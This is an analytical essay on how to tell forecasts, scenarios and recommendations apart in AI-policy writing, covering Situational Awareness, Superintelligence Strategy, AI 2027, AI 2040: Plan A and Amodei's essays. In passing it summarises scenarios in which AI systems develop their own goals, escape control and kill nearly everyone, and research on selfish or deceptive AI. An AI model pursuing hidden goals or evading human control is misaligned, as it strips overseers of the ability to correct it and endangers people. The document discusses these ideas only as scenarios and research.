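The long quarrel with Bohlen over how to describe Soviet aims is misleading in a similar way. In *The Bases of Soviet Action*, Bohlen wrote that undisputed features of the Soviet system, such as its heavy armament, were the solid basis for Western rearmament, whatever one thought of Soviet intentions. The dispute mattered for judging how likely war was and how to negotiate, but the decision to rearm didn't depend on it.

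### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher on OpenAI's alignment team, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, as a long series of essays on a public website. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. The computing power used to train AI and the efficiency of its algorithms have both grown by steady multiples each year. If that continues, AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.
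2. Companies could then run millions of automated researchers, which might squeeze a decade of progress into a year or less and lead to superintelligence.
3. This requires an enormous industrial build-out, with single data centres eventually costing around a trillion dollars. The United States and its allies should host them.
4. Security at the AI companies is so poor that China could steal both the models and the ideas behind them.
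5. Nobody yet knows how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The problem is probably solvable, but a rushed leap to superintelligence could go badly wrong.
6. Superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, so democracies have to stay ahead of China.
7. A start-up can't be trusted with such a technology. By about 2027 or 2028, the American government will take charge through some kind of national project.

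Aschenbrenner asks the government to treat AI companies' secrets as national secrets, to make it easier to build power plants and data centres, and to prepare for the project. He gives alignment its own chapter and connects it to the race, arguing that a country could use some months of a comfortable lead to work on safety, but not if the race were neck and neck. He doubts that an early arms-control treaty would hold, because either side could break out of it quickly, but he thinks that once the United States was clearly ahead, it could offer China a share of the benefits. He dismisses calls for an indefinite pause.

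Most of the clues suggest that the plan was written for security officials. Only a government could create the project it proposes, its title is a military expression, and its main analogy is the building of the atomic bomb. *Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024), a critique from within the AI safety community, counts 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", three concerned a race with China, and only one clearly meant a danger to humanity from AI itself. But the chapter on trillion-dollar data centres would interest investors at least as much as officials, and much of the early argument is addressed to people in San Francisco who already follow AI.

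Deogin's counts are good evidence about the intended reader but much weaker evidence about what Aschenbrenner fears. If he had worried most about losing control of AI and had tailored the essay to officials, he would still have written "national security" over and over, so the likelihood ratio is not far from 1.

Deogin also quotes Aschenbrenner as saying that the scenario that most keeps him up at night is China, or another adversary, stealing an automated AI researcher just before the leap to superintelligence. This passage looks more revealing, but he, like Vera, might have put theft first because officials would act on it. To find out whether he did, we need to know what he told people who had no particular interest in espionage.

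He had told some of them already. In a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, released as the essay came out, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo at OpenAI warning that its security was too weak to stop foreign theft, and had sent it to members of the board after a security incident. By his account, this angered the company's leaders and contributed to his dismissal in April 2024. OpenAI agrees that he raised the concerns but denies that they led to his departure. An employee has little to gain by going over his managers' heads about espionage unless he is worried, so the memo is far better evidence of his concern than the essay. Vera wrote about theft to put another fear in terms officials would recognize, whereas the risk of theft was probably itself a reason for Aschenbrenner's recommendations.

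His concern about alignment also predates the essay. In March 2023 he published *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* on his blog, arguing that the problem was solvable and that far too few capable people were working on it. He then joined the OpenAI team working on it and co-wrote *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which tested whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. The essay repeats his earlier view, with the same mixture of worry and optimism. An analyst who infers from Deogin's counts that Aschenbrenner had stopped caring about alignment, or that he secretly cared about nothing else, has to explain why he told researchers and officials much the same thing.

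### What the investment fund shows

Aschenbrenner also told Patel that he was starting an investment firm. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the firm, a hedge fund with the same name as the essay, managed more than $1.5 billion. It has bet heavily on companies that would profit from an AI build-out, including chip makers and electricity suppliers.

The fund is evidence that he believes the first three steps of his argument, because someone who expected AI progress to stall would expect to lose money and reputation on these bets. It is much weaker evidence that he believes the later steps, because chip and power companies could prosper whether or not China is close behind and whether or not alignment is hard. A person who thought the danger was extreme might refuse to profit from the build-out, or might invest because they thought it would happen anyway.

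The fund also makes his later public enthusiasm for huge data centres weaker evidence of what he believes, because a manager with money in power companies gains when other investors expect those data centres to be built. This doesn't apply to the memo or the 2023 blog post, which he wrote before the fund existed. The essay is more than a sales pitch. An investor who wanted only to raise money would have had little reason to include a long chapter on how AI might escape control, or to predict that the government would take the technology out of private hands.

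### The charge that a plan creates what it describes

Deogin's main complaint is about the essay's effects, and it draws on securitisation theory, which studies how issues come to count as matters of security. In this theory, someone with standing declares that a threat endangers the survival of something valued, and if the relevant audience agrees, measures that would normally be unthinkable become acceptable. The size of the harm doesn't settle whether an issue is treated this way. Deogin imagines a power station near a border whose pollution kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Nobody would expect that country to bomb the station, but if a missile from the same place killed five people, bombing the launch site would be a serious option.

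Deogin then draws on a 2023 study by Nathan Sears of threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the hole in the ozone layer. In some cases governments came to see a common danger and restrained themselves, while in others they saw a danger to their own nation and competed, as they did when early proposals for international control of atomic energy failed. Deogin argues that Aschenbrenner presents superintelligence as a danger to the nation. In Deogin's account, Aschenbrenner tells American officials that China is racing, they speed up, Chinese officials speed up in response, and the forecast comes true partly because he published it. Deogin thinks the American government might race even without a real competitor once it believed that national survival depended on winning. An unnamed scholar told Deogin that Aschenbrenner had chosen to make a large impact rather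 than a positive one.

The best reply is that Aschenbrenner sincerely believes in the race and did not invent it to please officials. He said the same things to a podcast audience made up largely of technologists, and he had warned his own employer about Chinese theft before he had a plan to promote. Deogin largely accepts this, and describes him as motivated by a belief that American values must prevail, not by pure nationalism. On this view, he believes a rival is catching up and is reporting the danger, so it would be unreasonable to ask him to keep quiet.

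This reply answers an accusation of bad faith, but Deogin's charge would hold even if Aschenbrenner meant every word. A sincere prediction can help bring about what it predicts, as when a depositor says publicly that a bank will fail. For the reply to succeed, Aschenbrenner must also be right that China would race even if the United States held back. If he is, the essay has little effect on China and gives American officials a useful warning, but if he is wrong, it could do real damage.

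Sears's cases don't settle this. Governments may have competed over atomic weapons because somebody framed them as a national matter, or the framing may have caught on because the rivalry was already bitter and the weapons were plainly useful in war. The chemicals that damage the ozone layer, by contrast, offered little military advantage. The history is therefore consistent with Deogin's argument but gives it only modest support.

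The charge changes how an analyst should classify some of Aschenbrenner's sentences. "The United States must win" is a recommendation. His statement that the government will launch a national project seems to be a forecast, but it is also a suggestion when read by the people who would launch the project. He may express confidence in it partly because he wants to make it happen. "China will race whatever America does" belongs near the top of the list of cruxes, because it is the belief on which he and Deogin most clearly disagree.

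### Superintelligence Strategy

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people. Four months later, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues against such a national project. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google and chaired an earlier government commission on AI and national security. Wang was running Scale AI at the time, a company that supplies training data to AI developers and has contracts with the American military.

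Their argument starts from three dangers: a rival state could use AI to dominate the others, terrorists could use it to make weapons, and people could lose control of it. They fear the loss of control most when AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster than anyone can follow. From there the reasoning goes as follows:

1. A state that rushes towards superintelligence threatens its rivals either way. If it keeps control of the AI, it can dominate them, and if it loses control, they may all perish.
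2. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop it, and they have the means. Large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage, whether by bribing staff, hacking the cooling system or, in the extreme, firing missiles.
3. So a bid for dominance invites sabotage, and governments that understand this won't make one. The authors call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say that it already exists.
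4. Governments should make the standoff more stable by explaining in advance what would provoke which response, placing data centres away from cities and eventually allowing inspections.
5. Meanwhile they should keep dangerous AI from terrorists, for instance by tracking advanced chips much as they track nuclear material, and strengthen their own economies and armed forces, for instance by making more chips at home.

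"Superintelligence Strategy" is plainly addressed to security officials. Its parts are deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness, which such officials already work on. The authors put it on a website named after national security and issued an "expert version". They also answer the objections that an official would raise. On a voluntary moratorium, for example, they say that militaries want exactly the capabilities that are supposed to trigger the halt, and that nobody could verify compliance.

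Yet for someone who fears losing control of AI, MAIM would achieve much of what a halt is meant to. Nobody could race to superintelligence, because rivals would sabotage the attempt. The authors reach this result without asking officials to trust China or care about alignment. It is therefore reasonable to suspect reframing. The authors may have proposed the plan because they fear losing control of AI, and justified it as deterrence because officials will accept that reason.

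Hendrycks's other work supports part of this. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argued that competition between companies and between militaries would favour selfish and deceptive AI systems, and that people might lose control of the future as a result. That year his centre also organised a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But *Superintelligence Strategy* states this fear openly. Loss of control is one of its three dangers and half the reason rivals would intervene. Hendrycks seems to have put his own concern into a framework he also believes in, which is closer to stressing and translating than to concealment. Deterrence may well be a second reason rather than a disguise, since MAIM also addresses the competition that worried him in 2023.

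His co-authors fit the suspicion less well. In December 2024, Schmidt told a general television audience on ABC's *This Week* that when a computer system can improve itself, people should seriously think about unplugging it. This matches the paper's warning about runaway AI research. Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling President Trump that America must win the AI war. In June 2025, three months after the paper, he moved to Meta to lead a new superintelligence laboratory.

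That career move doesn't prove that Wang never believed what he had signed, because the paper opposes a state's bid for dominance and does not ask companies to stop work. It is evidence against listing "nobody should build superintelligence soon" as one of Wang's cruxes, since a man who held that view would have been much less likely to take the job. The advertisement, too, was addressed to a president and appeared in a newspaper widely read in Washington, so by "win" Wang may have meant competitiveness, which the paper also supports.

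A hypothetical case helps to separate the three authors' cruxes. Suppose engineers found a way to spread AI training over thousands of small, hidden sites, so that sabotage no longer worked. Deterrence would collapse, and an author whose crux was deterrence would have to reconsider whether a national race was so unwise. Judging by his 2023 paper, Hendrycks would still oppose a race, but Wang might not. Nobody has asked them quite this question, so the analyst should record these guesses with low confidence.

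Deogin's charge applies to this plan too, but in an odd way. The authors say that MAIM already exists. But deterrence works only when both sides expect retaliation, and by telling both governments to expect it in a widely read paper, the authors help create that expectation. They mean their description to bring about what it describes, and would count that as a success. The danger is that a government that takes the paper seriously may prepare for sabotage long before anybody has agreed on what would justify it. The claim that MAIM already exists is therefore weaker evidence of belief than it looks, since the authors had good reason to make it even if they thought it only half true.

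### Urgency in national strategies, and who reads them

Aschenbrenner and *Superintelligence Strategy* both tell officials that time is short. Officials also write this way themselves. In *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) examined 22 AI strategies (1,068 pages) that European governments published between 2017 and early 2020. These documents deal mostly with adopting and governing ordinary AI, but their authors also have to move readers to act.

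The researchers found three recurring stories. In the first, governments attach values such as fairness to AI. In the second, they make AI familiar by linking it to national culture, as the Czech strategy does by recalling that a Czech writer coined the word "robot". In the third, they create urgency by setting hope beside fear. The Belgian strategy, for example, promises that AI will leave people more time for family and creativity, and soon afterwards warns that Belgium risks falling behind. Using software that scores the emotional tone of sentences, the researchers found mostly neutral or positive language, with a smaller share of negative sentences in most of the documents. The warnings came early in Iceland's strategy, throughout Belgium's and Austria's, and late in Germany's. These scores can confirm that the pattern exists, but they don't measure its effect on readers.

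The researchers learned something about the drafters' intentions by interviewing three policy advisers and having one of the research team sit on three drafting committees for six months. One adviser said the aim was to create "something like a political mandate for action". Another recalled a president imposing the rhetoric, in one case about the fear of missing an industrial revolution. Drafters also wanted to calm people. An adviser complained of media "hysteria" about AI and hoped to turn it into momentum.

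Governments in very different positions, from Finland to Cyprus, used much the same storylines in their strategies. Bucher and colleagues suggest that officials may copy one another partly to avoid blame, since a strategy that resembles everybody else's is hard to criticise. So a warning about falling behind, in a plan like Aschenbrenner's, reveals little about its author's beliefs. An analyst learns more from a plan's unusual details, such as Aschenbrenner's stated worry about one specific theft at one specific moment.

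The advisers in the study described a wide intended readership of companies, campaigners and ordinary citizens, and said that officials turn the documents into videos and press briefings to reach them. Other scholars had tended to assume that national strategies are written by and for policy professionals. One adviser described the addressees, vaguely, as "all those politically responsible". Bucher and colleagues also state that the public widely uses the strategies as reference points in debates about AI, but their evidence comes from the people who write the strategies. They did not study how anyone reads or responds to the documents. It is quite possible that a strategy meant for the whole nation is read mostly by consultants, academics and the officials who write the next one.

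A plan's actual readers can differ from its intended readers in other ways. Nitze wanted themes that could be preached to the American people, but the people could not read NSC-68 until 1975, when, according to Cardwell, the government apparently declassified it by accident. Most of its readers since then have been historians and students, who often judge it as analysis, although its authors needed signatures. Anyone could read *Situational Awareness* as soon as it was published, and in September 2024 Ivanka Trump recommended it to millions of followers on social media. If it later became known mainly as a guide for investors, that reflects who took it up and what its author did next. An analyst who worked backwards from those readers would misjudge whom he was trying to persuade in June 2024.

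## Separating forecast, scenario and recommendation in plans for the public

Nitze's team wrote a memorandum and Aschenbrenner wrote a long argument, but authors who want to reach the general public often write a story with dated events and an ending. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, a forecaster, says that a scenario feels more real and pressing than an abstract argument, and that people find it more compelling to read all the way through. But a story has to give dates and outcomes even for matters on which its author has no firm opinion, so readers have to work out which parts the author believes.

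### What each kind of text commits its author to

Suppose Vera writes that the government caps AI training runs in 2031.

In a *forecast*, that sentence comes with a stated or implied probability. If Vera calls the cap 70% likely, she is committed to believing it is about 70% likely. If 2031 passes without a cap, that doesn't show she was insincere, or even that she forecast badly, because she gave that outcome a 30% chance.

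A *scenario* commits Vera only to the claim that events could plausibly go this way, and to whatever she tells readers about how she chose the story. Calling it her best guess commits her to more than calling it an illustration.

In a *recommendation*, Vera commits herself to believing that the cap would be better than the alternatives she knows of. She may still fully expect the government to refuse. But every recommendation includes a forecast, in this case that things would go better if the government adopted the cap. If she privately thinks the cap would achieve nothing, her recommendation is insincere, however likely the government is to adopt it.

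A detailed scenario is almost bound to be wrong somewhere. If it includes ten independent events that are each 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Choosing the most likely event at every point doesn't solve this, and it can also make the story unrealistically uneventful. Lifland gives the example of a startling event that has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. An author who always chose the most likely outcome would leave it out every month and write two uneventful years, yet the chance of at least one such event in that time is about 52%. A realistic story therefore includes some events that its authors thought unlikely.

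### The median year and the modal year

Dates cause the most confusion, because a forecaster can sum up the same uncertainty in different ways. The *median* year is the year by which an event is 50% likely to have happened. The *modal* year is the single year in which it is most likely to happen. Suppose Vera makes the following forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

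| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 6% | 6% |
| 2029 | 12% | 18% |
| 2030 | 10% | 28% |
| 2031 | 8% | 36% |
| 2032 | 6% | 42% |
| 2033 | 5% | 47% |
| 2034 | 4% | 51% |
| 2035 | 4% | 55% |
| 2036 | 4% | 59% |
| Later or never | 41% | |

Vera's modal year is 2029 and her median is 2034. She can truthfully say both that 2029 is the most likely year for AGI and that she would bet four to one against it arriving by the end of that year. Her median is later because AGI can't arrive much earlier than the first rows of the table, but it could arrive decades later. Similarly, a train may arrive on time more often than at any other minute, but its median arrival is a little late because it is occasionally two hours late and never two hours early.

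Vera's median can also move without any change in her view of the technology. If 2029 ends without AGI, she has to rule out the first two rows and spread their 18% over the rest. Her median then moves to 2036, and a newspaper could report that she had pushed her forecast back by two years.

### Why AI 2027 kept its date

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) tells the story of an American company that automates its own research. In early 2027 its AI systems come close to automating all of its programming, and China steals the most advanced one. By the end of that year the company has superintelligence. Its AIs have developed goals of their own, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending the committee decides to keep racing, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows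 down for a few months and switches to a safer design, and humanity survives.

The foreword presents the scenario as the authors' best guess, not "a recommendation or exhortation", and says that their goal is "predictive accuracy". They therefore claimed more than plausibility. Lifland told AXRP that they tried to choose the most likely course on the most important points, such as timing, misalignment and the government's involvement, and then had to fill in details that they knew were unlikely. For example, they gave a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific goals that they chose for the AIs to develop.

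The authors' forecasts for AGI differed from one another and from the year in their title. When the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland has explained why they kept 2027. The scenario was supposed to represent Kokotajlo's view, because the team preferred to give one person the final say rather than write by committee, and his median was 2027 when they began drafting in early 2024. By the time he moved to 2028, in February 2025, they had a near-final draft, and shifting every event by a year would have taken a lot of work. The other authors thought 2027 plausible enough to go along with it.

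Lifland added that he had probably given some weight to the value of telling people that things could get crazy very soon. He wasn't sure whether this had affected the decision, and said that the story's potential to spread had not been an explicit consideration. This admission was against his interest, so it is stronger evidence than a denial would have been. The analyst should record more than one cause for the date: Kokotajlo's earlier belief, the work of rewriting, and possibly a wish to warn people.

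There is good evidence that the old belief was sincere. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* collects both men's past statements, and Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 since late 2022. In February 2024 he wrote that he expected to need some money within three years, because the chance of AGI would reach 50% around then. He had little reason to exaggerate for effect when planning his own finances.

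### Did the title mislead the public?

Critics objected that authors with medians of 2028 and 2031 should have set the story in 2029 or 2030. They argued that 2027 was the date to expect if every advance came without setbacks. When the year passed uneventfully, they said, the public would laugh at the authors and forget the warning. Some critics thought it slightly dishonest to choose the most likely year at all.

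Lifland answered that the modal year is a fair choice if it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the author's forecast and the author is open about it. Vera could set a scenario at the end of 2029, which is just inside this range at the 18th percentile of her forecast. Other defenders replied that it is prudent to warn people about a disaster that might come much sooner than they expect, even when the chance is below 50%.

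The authors were fairly open. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote in their launch post that they were "highly uncertain, of course", and the foreword describes the story as one of many possible futures. In the same month they said publicly that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. But they didn't add the sentence explaining that 2027 was their modal year, with somewhat later medians, until November 2025. Lifland later told AXRP something slightly weaker than that sentence, that everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the most likely.

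A careful reader could therefore have found out what the authors believed, but someone who saw only the title and a few headlines would have thought them much more confident than they were. This matters because they chose to write a scenario partly to reach a wide audience, and many people in that audience will never read the foreword. Lifland says they wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look too sure of it, but they took no similar precaution with the date in the title.

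### The "delay"

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. The Irish Examiner ran the Guardian's story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which said that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a "Leading AI Doomsayer" who was rethinking the date of humanity's end.

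The AI Futures Project objected that these stories contained up to three mistakes. Some implied that the authors had once been confident about 2027. Some compared the old modal year with a new median, as if Vera had suddenly gone from 2029 to 2034. Some attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the project's website had calculated from Lifland's assumptions. The group conceded that the second mistake was easy to make because it had not reported its old medians prominently.

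The newspapers were right about the direction, however. Both men had moved their medians for AGI later since April 2025, as these figures from the project's own records show. (The last row applies a shift of about a year and a half, which the group announced that April.)

| Date of the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, drafting begins | 2027 | 2038 |
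| April 2025, *AI 2027* appears | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Lifland's forecast had moved by about three and a half years, and Kokotajlo's by about two and a half. Anyone who compared the title with Lifland's January 2026 forecast would instead have found a delay of about eight years.

The records are also evidence against the suspicion that the group chooses its dates to cause alarm. A group doing that would have had little reason to publish later dates during 2025 and provide material for headlines about a retreat. Lifland also admits that he has forgotten why he moved his date from 2038 to 2035 in 2024, and thinks it was partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI soon. Forecasters gain some credit for changing their minds in public, so these statements harm their reputations less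 than they might seem to, but the statements still fit honest reporting better than a campaign to cause alarm.

### How the dates came forward again

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) then checked the group's own scenario against events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February, they found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A different way of averaging would have given 75% or 84%, but they thought it less reliable and led with the less flattering figure. At 65%, the leap from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. That range doesn't account for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff. By July, newer data suggested that progress was at about 75% of the scenario's pace.

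In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the forecasts forward. It focused on an earlier milestone than AGI, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was the growing length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every four months, rather than every 5.5. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made the dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), but felt somewhat more confident in them.

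The big change came on 10 November, after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. All the authors now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35–65%.

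This update combines a forecast with a recommendation for an industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace, followed by an international agreement. An early date strengthens the case for a pause, which may make readers suspicious, but they can check the reasoning because the authors explain what changed their minds and admit how badly their model had done. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so it won't count as wrong if governments impose the pause and no superhuman researcher appears in 2027. Lifland and his co-authors hope their forecast will help prevent what it predicts, the opposite of Deogin's complaint that Aschenbrenner's might help to fulfil itself.

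Some people take the METR report seriously but don't accept the new dates. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the report is evidence only about the automation of AI research. People who expect AGI to take much longer usually think that something outside AI research will hold it back, such as the difficulty of collecting data in other fields, and the report doesn't address that. This objection is to the authors' inference, and it applies even if their forecast is sincere.

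A forecast's accuracy is evidence of its author's skill, but it doesn't show whether the author believed the forecast. In January 2026 the title of *AI 2027* looked wrong, and some people took this as a sign that the authors had knowingly raised a false alarm. By November it looked much better, and others may take that as proof of their honesty. Both inferences are mistaken, because Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when he began the story and 2028 in April 2025, whatever happens to AI afterwards. A sincere forecaster may be wrong by decades, and an advocate who picks a frightening date at random may turn out to be right. To find out whether a date reported a belief, an analyst needs to know what the author was saying elsewhere at the time.

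### What AI 2040: Plan A recommends

The AI Futures Project's second big story reverses the relation between the title and the authors' beliefs. The year in *AI 2027* was close to what they expected, while the year in *AI 2040: Plan A* is a target. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to hold it back for ten years. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from July 2026, Kokotajlo lists four principles behind the deal:

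1. Buy time. Governments forbid companies to let AI improve itself at top speed, so that progress continues at a steadier pace.
2. Make research transparent. Companies publish how they train their AI systems and what happens in their research data centres, though customers' conversations stay private.
3. Spread AI widely. Companies in several countries are able to catch up, and nobody gets a monopoly.
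4. Keep progress reversible. If the deal collapses, the data centres built under it can be destroyed, so that a new race wouldn't start with far more computing power than the old one.

Each government regulates its own companies and can see what the others are doing. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI that matches top human experts and use enormous numbers of these AIs to work on alignment. They go on to superintelligence only after they have solved alignment. Meanwhile the economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs.

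The plan's authors give a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt something like it. If they did, Kokotajlo thinks the risk of total catastrophe would still be roughly 15%, which he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". Together, these estimates imply a chance of about 4–17% that the world follows such a plan and avoids catastrophe. He thinks the most likely cause of failure would be regulators approving a dangerous AI they believed to be safe, probably in the early years.

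The 15% estimate rests mostly on judgement. Kokotajlo's team has run about ten role-playing exercises in which the two governments start out willing to make such a deal. These exercises went much better on average than those without a deal, but some still ended badly. In roughly two of them, governments restricted computing power without making research transparent, alignment research made little progress, and a later government lifted the limits and lost control.

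Kokotajlo says a major deal with China is unlikely, as are full research transparency and making companies slow down significantly. When Axios asked him about the political obstacles, he said it was still good to recommend "what would actually be good", even to an audience that would probably not listen. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the plan also gives voters a baseline, so they can ask whether a politician's proposal leads anywhere better. He adds that political change tends to come in a crisis, when people with a plausible plan ready have an advantage.

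Politics still shaped the plan. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the authors did not want to recommend that everyone obey them forever. They chose what they thought best among the measures they could at least imagine a government taking. So the plan differs from what they expect to happen, and somewhat from what they would do if they ruled the world.

### What the story alone would suggest

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, and he thought superintelligence would probably follow soon afterwards. Someone who read only the story in *AI 2040*, which he co-wrote, would probably conclude that its authors expect superintelligence around 2040. The story's deal with China begins in 2029, so by his estimate there was an even chance that it would come too late to do what it does in the story. He now wishes they had shown the United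 States regulating its own companies first, partly because negotiations with China might take too long.

Kokotajlo thinks people will not solve the problem of controlling AI in time, and that what really happens will be worse than Plan A. The same reader might think the authors are optimistic, because the story goes well. It goes well because the American government is wise by what Alexander calls "narrative fiat", although the authors tried to make every other country behave believably.

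The story also includes events that the authors predict but don't necessarily want. Kokotajlo's rule of thumb is that everything except the main recommendations is a prediction of what would happen if governments followed them. For instance, Americans in the story receive a larger share of the income from AI than foreigners do. Kokotajlo would prefer equal shares in the long run, but he thought a real government would favour its own citizens. The authors published a supplement to separate their assumptions from their advice, and he admits that they could have made the difference clearer.

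Some details are there only to make the story work. Alexander says that superintelligence arrives soon after 2040 in the story for "narrative flow", and that if the AIs then wanted until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them the time. A single story also doesn't show where its authors disagreed. Kokotajlo pushed for total research transparency, while others on the team thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. A reader who assumed all six authors considered transparency equally important would be wrong about some of them.

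Kokotajlo recommends Plan A because he thinks the alternatives he knows of are worse. He gave the odds freely in a public interview the month the plan came out, and the plan itself includes a branch in which regulators make the fatal mistake he fears most. A reader who only later comes across the odds may wrongly conclude that the authors were hiding their pessimism behind a happy ending or never believed in the plan.

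## Weighing rival explanations of an omission in Dario Amodei's essays

Readers can look up Kokotajlo's odds, but it is harder to tell what Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects. People who have read the same essays and interviews disagree about whether he believes in superintelligence at all.

In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about how much good AI could do if people handled its risks well. It describes "powerful AI", a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks for weeks, and runs as millions of copies that work 10 to 100 times faster than people. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and predicts that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years.

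That would be a huge change, but many of Amodei's peers expect far more. They talk about machines that assemble things atom by atom (nanotechnology) or surrounding the sun with solar collectors (a "Dyson sphere"), possibly within years of AI overtaking the best human experts. One critic of the essay thought if AI reached that point in 2027 and people then went as fast as possible, energy production would grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035. Amodei's forecast includes nothing on this scale.

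### The rules Amodei says he follows

In the introduction to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei explains why he and Anthropic had said so little about the benefits of AI. He says companies that praise their own technology can sound like propagandists, and he dislikes the grandiosity of AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. He also thinks a science-fiction tone, with uploaded minds and space travel, makes people take claims about AI less seriously because such claims read like "a fantasy for a narrow subculture". He adds that his concern is the tone and its cultural baggage, not whether these technologies are possible or likely.

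In a footnote, Amodei predicts that a few readers will find his picture "pretty tame". He tells them to "touch grass", internet slang for getting out more, and adds that "tame is good from a societal perspective".

The second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), covers the risks. Amodei shared it beforehand with the news outlet Axios, whose *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he worries government, technology companies and the public are vastly underestimating what could go wrong. In the essay, he asks readers to imagine that they are the national security adviser of a major state, and complains that many American policymakers deny that AI has any risks, so he was probably writing for officials as well as the public.

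Amodei sets himself three rules for discussing risk:

- **Avoid "doomerism".** He means the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". In 2023 and 2024, he says, some of the least sensible people used "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, which led to a backlash.
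- **Acknowledge uncertainty.** "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood," he writes.
- **"Intervene as surgically as possible."** Governments should begin with simple rules that impose the least burden needed. He thinks there is a decent chance that much stronger action will eventually be justified, but only with better evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

An author who followed these rules would probably leave Dyson spheres out of a public essay whether or not he expected them, so the omission alone is weak evidence about Amodei's beliefs.

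### RobertM's argument

In April 2026 RobertM, who writes about AI risk under that name, argued that Amodei probably does not believe in superintelligence and that many people's relationship with Anthropic depends on thinking he does. RobertM used "superintelligence" to refer to what can be called the *strong view*, which holds that intelligence beyond the human level would bring much more power to steer the world, and that building systems that intelligent is practical. Someone can expect AI to beat the best humans without holding the strong view.

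RobertM's evidence covers 13 years. The earliest item is a 2013 discussion of AI strategy, which RobertM concedes does not strongly support the conclusion as a whole, although one of Amodei's remarks seemed revealing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper with Amodei as first author, says that researchers can discuss AI accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligence. On a conference panel in 2017, Amodei said that people might need only AI that performs "particular engineering tasks", rather than a "sovereign", an AI that decides how human society should work. RobertM thought that somebody who expected superintelligence would have asked how to stop at that point without accidentally passing it. The evidence also includes *Machines of Loving Grace* itself and the accounts of several Anthropic employees, who told RobertM that Amodei was less convinced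 about superintelligence than they were.

RobertM considered only one other explanation, that Amodei holds the strong view and conceals it for strategic reasons, but said there might be more. People who replied suggested several. All of them account for the omission, so the omission can't show which is right. An analyst has to work out what else each explanation implies, then look for statements made in situations where the supposed reason for silence didn't apply.

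| Explanation | What Amodei should say or do elsewhere if it is right |
|---|---|
| He holds the strong view but leaves it out to keep readers | Speak more boldly to people who already take extreme futures seriously, and in public stay silent about the strong view without arguing against it |
| He thinks intelligence has diminishing returns | Give the same reasons for limits to everyone, including people who dislike them |
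| He is describing a future in which people choose to go slowly | Say that faster change is possible but undesirable, and support ways of keeping to the slower pace |
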